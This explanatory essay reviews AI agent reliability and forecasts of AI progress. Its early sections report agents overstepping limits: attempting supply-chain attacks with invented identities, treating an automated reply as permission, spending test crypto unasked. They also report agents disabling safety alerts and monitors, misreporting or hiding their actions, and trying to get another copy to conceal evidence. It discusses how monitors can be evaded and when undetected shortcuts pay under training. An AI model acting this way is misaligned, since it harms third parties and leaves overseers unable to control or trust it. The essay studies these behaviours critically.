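In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but noted that several attempts came close to succeeding.

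The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, isn't a good estimate of how often agents behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it does to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed which networks were in scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't fully explain their behaviour. AISI couldn't determine how far the agents believed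 they were acting in a fictional scenario.

In September, AISI tested three OpenAI models in a full simulation, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so these rates don't show how much more willing Astra was. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation.

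In simulated runs, Astra pursued supply chain attacks far less often when its instructions forbade internet access. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it. If the lower rate held, Astra would still pursue such attacks in about 40 of 10,000 similar jobs.

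### Releases and incidents since September

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. At the same time, it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles.

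Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed two incidents from its own coding work (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it took this as a reason to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

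OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then the company had resumed training its most capable models after a pause, but with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. That makes them harder to supervise, because a person who reads only the report won't know where to look for problems.

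### Ordinary work

Newer models appear to behave better in more ordinary settings. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the Princeton study's customer-service tests.

These findings are compatible with AISI's because the incentives differ. A customer-service agent that gives a refund against company policy usually fails the task, since the booking database ends up wrong. In a hacking challenge, an agent may be able to reach its goal by going beyond what it is allowed to do, and AISI had removed filters that would normally get in the way. A model that follows rules well when breaking them gains nothing can therefore still break them when there seems to be no other way to complete a hard task.

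Ordinary work also includes some hard tasks. The agents that disabled alerts and a monitor were doing coding jobs inside OpenAI, not a hacking test. Calculating a rate from those cases would require knowing how many similar jobs went well. OpenAI's comparison is also relative, so even half as many flags could be too many for a company that wants to leave an agent unattended.

### Failures of agency or of alignment

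People disagree about whether agents fail because they lack agency or alignment. Agency here means the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, despite obstacles. An aligned agent pursues the goal its developers and users intended, within the limits they set.

In 2025, sceptics pointed out that models with wide knowledge were very bad at doing things. Claude made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending business, and it played Pokémon worse than a child. The sceptics argued that an agent with ability but the wrong goal would look competent at something, whereas these agents floundered. Others replied that the models already had much of the necessary ability, but developers had barely begun to train them to use it on such tasks.

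The agents in AISI's tests kept working towards their assigned goal but used methods that nobody wanted, which is closer to what the sceptics said a failure of alignment would look like. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are a better example of missing ability, because they kept their weak experimental designs despite criticism.

One way to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability is to change the instructions or the rewards and see whether the failure goes away. Astra almost always complied when the instructions forbade internet use, so it was able to stay in bounds. METR could run a similar test on Sol by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks on which it cheated, to see whether Sol can solve them without cheating.

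Some failures belong in both categories. Astra accepted an automated reply as permission, and the GPT-6.1 Sol agent treated a ban on messages as a reason to switch off alerts. An agent that acts on convenient misreadings can't be trusted with authority. It is also likely to accept a flawed proof or decide too early that a bug is fixed, which would make it worse at long tasks even if its goals were good.

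### Whether better rewards and oversight are enough

If the problem lies in what developers reward, a new architecture won't solve it. LeCun's planner would choose whichever action had the best predicted result, and Sutton's agent would learn whatever behaviour earned reward. Either might use the colleague's password if success were measured without regard to how it got access.

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement over Sol to changes in training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. But GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse at staying within its scope, so developers can't count on each new model behaving better than the last.

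Punishing bad behaviour works only as well as the developer can detect it. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a hard task, 0 for failing, and −1 if a monitor catches it taking a shortcut. Honest work passes 20% of the time, and a shortcut always passes unless it is caught. If the monitor catches half of the shortcuts, they earn 0 on average, compared with 0.2 for honest work, so training favours honesty. If the model finds a kind of shortcut that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that shortcut earns 0.8 on average, and training favours it heavily.

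For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. It credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, which would push a model to hide its intentions there. It would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already shared incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some grounds for METR's worry, because the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

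Software can enforce some limits whatever the model has learned. It can block network access so that an agent can't attack another company, and it can prevent the agent from changing or removing its monitor. These restrictions also make agents less useful, and AISI warns that the restrictions may become less dependable as models get better at escaping them. Asking for permission has a drawback too, because an agent that asked before 5% of its actions would interrupt someone ten times in a job of 200 tool calls.

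Developers also have to know which limits to enforce. OpenAI had thought to stop the agent from sending chat messages, but apparently not from switching off the alerts.

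## Forecasts and the premises behind them

The argument that today's methods will produce reliable agents has six premises, one of which is that developers will manage to keep agents within limits.

1. Agents keep making fewer errors per step and get better at recovering from the ones they make.
2. Skills learned on tasks that a program can check carry over to work that no program can check.
3. Notes and long contexts do for an agent what learning on the job does for a person.
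4. Software around the model catches most of the remaining errors.
5. Agents become more willing to respect limits at least as fast as they become able to get around them.
6. Money and computing power hold out until the rest has happened.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only 26% of the time. That probably understates the chance of reliable agents, because the premises aren't independent and few jobs need all of them. A training method that made models learn faster would help with the first three, and an agent that only books invoices needs very little transfer. Still, because the probabilities multiply, someone can find every premise plausible and doubt the conclusion.

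### Who accepts which premise

Almost everyone expects agents to make fewer errors, but they disagree about how fast this will happen. Karpathy and the Princeton researchers expect each tenfold cut in failures to take about as much work as the one before. LeCun comes closest to rejecting that expectation of fewer errors, because he thinks errors must build up in any model that generates one token at a time.

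More people dispute the premise about transfer, including Sutskever, Thane Ruthenis and the forecaster Ege Erdil. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, also doubts that models will soon transfer skills as people do, but she thinks developers can do without this by training models directly on the work they want done.

The optimists have some new evidence on this point from TasteVal, a test of how well models design experiments and interpret the results, described in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). On its eight AI development tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. Kirgis and colleagues had found that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, designed experiments badly, though it ran them well, so this may be progress on a known weakness. But TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, and AI development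 is the field where AI companies have the most data and the strongest reason to train their models.

Cotra thinks notes can largely stand in for learning on the job, while Patel and Sutton don't. Ryan Greenblatt expects ordinary fine-tuning, rather than notes, to replace much of that learning. Cognizant's researchers and Osmani expect a great deal from software. Ruthenis sees the constant need for scaffolds as a sign that the models lack something.

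Some forecasters who expect very fast progress in capability are pessimistic about obedience. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, which is among the fastest current forecasts. They also say that companies are not on track to align such a system. They are therefore predicting agents that are extremely capable but too untrustworthy to count as reliable.

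The premise about money depends on how much further developers can scale training compute. In 2023 they could still increase it quickly by buying more of the chips already on the market. Once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars, further growth depends on new data centres and chip factories, which take years to build. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to replace nearly all remote workers before this fast growth ended. Cotra gave that about a 25% chance. Erdil expected growth to become difficult between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations per training run, which is at least a thousand times what Xiaomi used to pretrain its larger model.

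### The dialogue of November 2023

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave those estimates in a three-hour written discussion that Habryka organised. He asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years. Cotra, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Erdil, at Epoch AI, gave 40.

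Cotra gave robustness as one reason for her longer estimate, since models behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs that people handled much better. Kokotajlo replied that agents could make some errors, as long as they noticed them and recovered well enough for a large group of agents to keep making progress.

The arithmetic supports his view as long as errors can be undone. In the earlier example of an agent that stays on course about 95% of the time, doubling its chance of recovering from an error raises that figure to 97.6%, and so does halving its error rate. But an agent can't recover from deleting a database that has no backup, so for errors like that, only a lower error rate helps.

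Cotra agreed that agents would have to cope with errors rather than avoid them all, but she asked whether this would take four years or longer. Like Karpathy later, she pointed to self-driving cars, which had needed larger networks and years of extra engineering to handle rare or hostile situations.

Cotra was also unimpressed by in-context learning. People had admired GPT-3 for translating a sentence into French after seeing a few examples, but it already knew both languages and learned only that it was supposed to translate. GPT-4 could learn the rules of a new game, though it was far worse at this than at programming. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, and she saw nothing like that range in language models. She didn't think this would stop AI from transforming the economy, because models had absorbed much of what they needed in pretraining and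 could reason aloud about each new lesson and store it outside the network. But each of these workarounds would take time, and when the median is only four years, almost any doubt lengthens the estimate.

Kokotajlo found the case plausible in the abstract but less convincing when he pictured a specific job. GPT-4 could already program fairly well, so an AI that could do an OpenAI engineer's work didn't seem ten years away to him.

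Erdil's case rested mostly on obstacles he couldn't name. He gave a 50% chance that models forecasting AI from computing power included most of what mattered, and thought any particular obstacle he could name was unlikely to be the one they left out. In an example from his own experience, he had accepted an upper limit on the compute AI would need, based on how much "computation" evolution had used, and only later noticed that the argument needed a correction. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he hadn't known that when he accepted the argument.

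He expected that agents in ten years might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug slow and complex code, and be poor at choosing which research to pursue. He also mentioned reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses, even though its training data probably contained a full solution to the game.

Nobody can refute the claim that some unnamed obstacle remains, but the claim doesn't support a particular date either. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 rather than three or 300. Erdil answered that his median reflected the odds at which he would bet, and that he couldn't easily justify it. He gave a one in three chance of more than 75 years.

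They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would multiply a forecast to allow for delays. Kokotajlo said this made sense for plans built by imagining one step after another, but not for trends. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for late projects. His argument is good for forecasts of how long a task an agent can do, which people have measured for years. It is weaker for the claim that such an agent could replace an employee, since no trend line connects the two.

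### Six stages

Kokotajlo then described a sequence of events and asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 would seem at each stage. Readers often took the sequence for his forecast. He later explained that it was a thought experiment and that his median for AGI was 2027, about a year after the sequence ended.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
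| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2024: developers train it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a still larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025: most faults are gone, and millions of people treat it as a colleague | 90% | 75% | 30% |
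| Early 2026: AI does almost all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Third quarter of 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Events happened in a similar order but more slowly. One later commenter suggested multiplying every delay by 1.7. With that adjustment, the trained assistant arrived in the second quarter of 2025 with OpenAI's o3, the next stage arrived at the end of 2025, and the trusted colleague was due at the end of 2026. If the same ratio held, AI would do almost all AI research by about September 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2028. Two stages are very little evidence for a constant ratio, though.

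In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached the trusted-colleague stage, except that models still didn't learn continuously. Others in the discussion thought this was true for programmers but not for most people, who still didn't let agents run their errands. The description of that stage also included agents whose faults had mostly been fixed. That hadn't happened by the autumn, when OpenAI shelved a model because it didn't stay within its authorised tasks.

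If the stage had arrived as described, Erdil should have given AGI a 30% chance. He didn't, and concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive when he chose that number. He had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge.

### How the three changed their minds

Around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote that she had made her estimate much shorter because agents were improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had helped fund a set of agent benchmarks and expected models to master them in 2 to 3 years, but they seemed likely to need only 1 to 1.5. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use, but none existed. She said that if such an assistant had also existed, her estimate would have matched Kokotajlo's.

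Her two surprises were in different directions because a benchmark score rises whenever an agent succeeds more often, but people give an agent their credit card only when it rarely fails.

The missing assistant didn't trouble Kokotajlo, because he had never expected agents to be reliable early. He predicted that the best AIs would become reliable only after AI had taken over AI research, and even then only if they wanted to be. He thought that by the end of 2025 an agent would be able to write machine-learning papers, but that the papers would be full of bugs and almost always unimportant. He thought agents might do such research properly two years later. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues got from agents in 2026 fit his prediction for 2025 quite well, though they came a few months late.

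Erdil cut his median forecast from 40 years to 30. AI companies' revenue and models' mathematical ability had grown much faster than he expected, but he thought progress had only kept to trend in agency and coherence over long contexts, the abilities that matter most for reliability.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a disagreement they could test. Kokotajlo, who doesn't program, had ideas for experiments on AI models. He expected that within four years AI assistants could write and debug the code for most of them while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. Less than three years later, agents did nearly all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' two research projects, so Kokotajlo seems to have been right.

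A test that Cotra put to Erdil in 2023 is harder to judge. She asked him to imagine a model trained on some kinds of video game that became decent at a completely different kind after about an hour of play. Erdil said this would move him substantially towards her view. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look like such a demonstration, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it had been trained on. Cotra had pointed out in the dialogue that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about this.

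### AI 2027 and its sequels

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

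Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put his median for AGI at 2031 when it came out. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 that November. Forecasts then shifted earlier, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

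Earlier in 2026, the group also graded its own scenario and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, so a year of the scenario took about a year and a half. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it, but AI was speeding up the companies' own programming and research by only 17% of the predicted amount.

The original forecasting model relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether to expect the trend to steepen, and the answer changes the forecast enormously.

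They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and this extra 0.5 doubles every six months, programmers will be three times as fast in a year and nine times as fast in two. Uplift is a closer measure of useful work than a benchmark score, but it is still weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that makes mistakes can speed up a programmer if the mistakes are easy to spot.

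### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The group greatly shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individuals could gain that much while the company's progress only about doubled in speed if, for example, everyone was waiting for the same computers to finish their experiments. The staff may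 also have overestimated.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which follows if it caused about 80% of the extra 0.9. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

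Lifland and colleagues reached these forecasts in several ways. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. They also ran their full model with many different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, so the runs they kept were very unlikely under the model. Those runs may be the right ones, but METR's estimate may also be too high, or the model may be wrong in a way no choice of assumptions can fix. The group looked for the reason the model failed and reached no firm conclusion.

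Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help competitors go faster. He added that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

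Other forecasters changed their views too. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, now expects AI that can fully improve itself in 2027 instead of 2028, partly because of TasteVal. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

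### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam thinks the whole approach overestimates what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses AI companies' own records of everyday work. At OpenAI, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* figure is more than 100 times as long.

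If the hazard rate were constant, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would mean a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a misunderstood request. Such failures could persist while the 50% horizon keeps growing.

Naam also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. He points out that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Both claims can be true, because a company can also spend more on staff and small experiments.

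Naam's figures and METR's are also compatible, because research can speed up a great deal while agents remain unreliable, as long as people or programs can easily recognise the failures.

### Ruthenis and the question of agency

Ruthenis expected no such acceleration. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, he argued that language models succeed on problems whose solutions resemble something in their training data, and that further training only adds more such solutions. In his view, real agency requires pursuing a goal even after the task has grown far beyond anything the model has memorised. He thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been, and that software agents failed once a codebase became complex.

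His main evidence was the failure of scaffolds. He argued that if the models had contained even the beginnings of real autonomy, the simplest AutoGPT set-up of early 2023 would have brought it out. That inference is too quick, because a model can have most of the abilities a task needs and show no sign of them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from zero to a nearly perfect score on one ARC-AGI-3 game when it was given a specially built scaffold. The AutoGPT failures are also evidence only about the models of that time. Developers have since trained agency into models, whether or not the 2023 models had any to bring out.

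Commenters asked what would change his mind. One complained that his answers, such as finishing a Pokémon game on the first try or solving programming altogether, amounted to waiting until AGI had arrived. Another defended him, arguing that AI researchers have often mistaken impressive milestones for general intelligence, so there may be no good intermediate test. If so, his view is hard to refute early enough for the refutation to matter, though he also made predictions that people can check.

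He has done badly on several of these predictions. He expected his rivals' views to lose most of their support by the end of 2025, but they gained support. He said that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved open Erdős problems, and software checked the proofs. Agents also translated Bun's half a million lines of code, although under close supervision. He had made an exception for mathematics, saying that if AI solved it, his other predictions might not hold. AI is still far from solving all of mathematics, but it has come much further than he expected.

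His criticism of benchmarks has held up better. He said METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, and Naam's figures suggest that this makes a large difference. His claim that training works mainly where checking is easy also holds up, since the mathematical results come from a field with perfect checking. He expected the missing insights to take another 5 to 15 years, so they would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

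### Longer forecasts

Karpathy said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. LeCun still rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed claims that Astra was AGI. All three views are compatible with agents becoming more useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median estimate of 80% that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050. A separate group of superforecasters, people with good records on other questions, chose 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey came before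 METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert substantially underestimates progress.

### Predictions that failed

Most forecasts that have clearly failed since 2023 were too cautious. Erdil expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and models reached that standard in less than two. He expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year by 2033, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly passed that rate by the summer of 2026. Cotra was too cautious about benchmarks, Greenblatt about the speed-up of research, and AI Futures, in its model, about both the speed-up and its date. Erdil later said his predictions had been consistently too pessimistic because he had allowed for a bottleneck in scaling.

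The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about dependable use. Cotra expected working personal assistants by 2024. *AI 2027* forecast that agents would handle far longer tasks than they can yet do at 80% success in ordinary work. Cotra also recalls employees of AI companies who predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

This pattern suggests that forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do at its best and overestimate how soon people can rely on it. However, this isn't a fair sample of forecasters, because it consists of people who wrote down and publicized their predictions, and several of them talk to one another regularly. Someone who was right in 2023 may also have been right for the wrong reason.

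### What the forecasts are about

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that outperforms the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that can fully improve itself | 2027 |
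| Karpathy, 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Erdil, around the end of 2024 | Automation of all remote jobs | About 30 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

Almost none of these milestones require reliability. An AI researcher could be superhuman even if 95% of its ideas failed, because experiments would show which ones worked, but a payroll agent that failed 5% of the time would be useless. Automating all white-collar work would require reliable agents because it includes jobs like payroll, and this is one reason to expect it to come later.

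Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that if the trend continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. If METR's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach at least 128 hours, or about three working weeks, a year later. But an agent that succeeds half the time on 128-hour tasks would have a 99% horizon of just under two hours with a constant hazard rate, or about seven minutes with a Weibull shape of 0.6.

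According to one forecast that specifies a success rate, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), agents are unlikely to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. In Naam's version of METR's chart, the 80% horizon reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would reach one month almost exactly at the start of 2028. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would take until late 2029 at the same rate. Naam finds that progress on OpenAI's real tasks has been slower than that.
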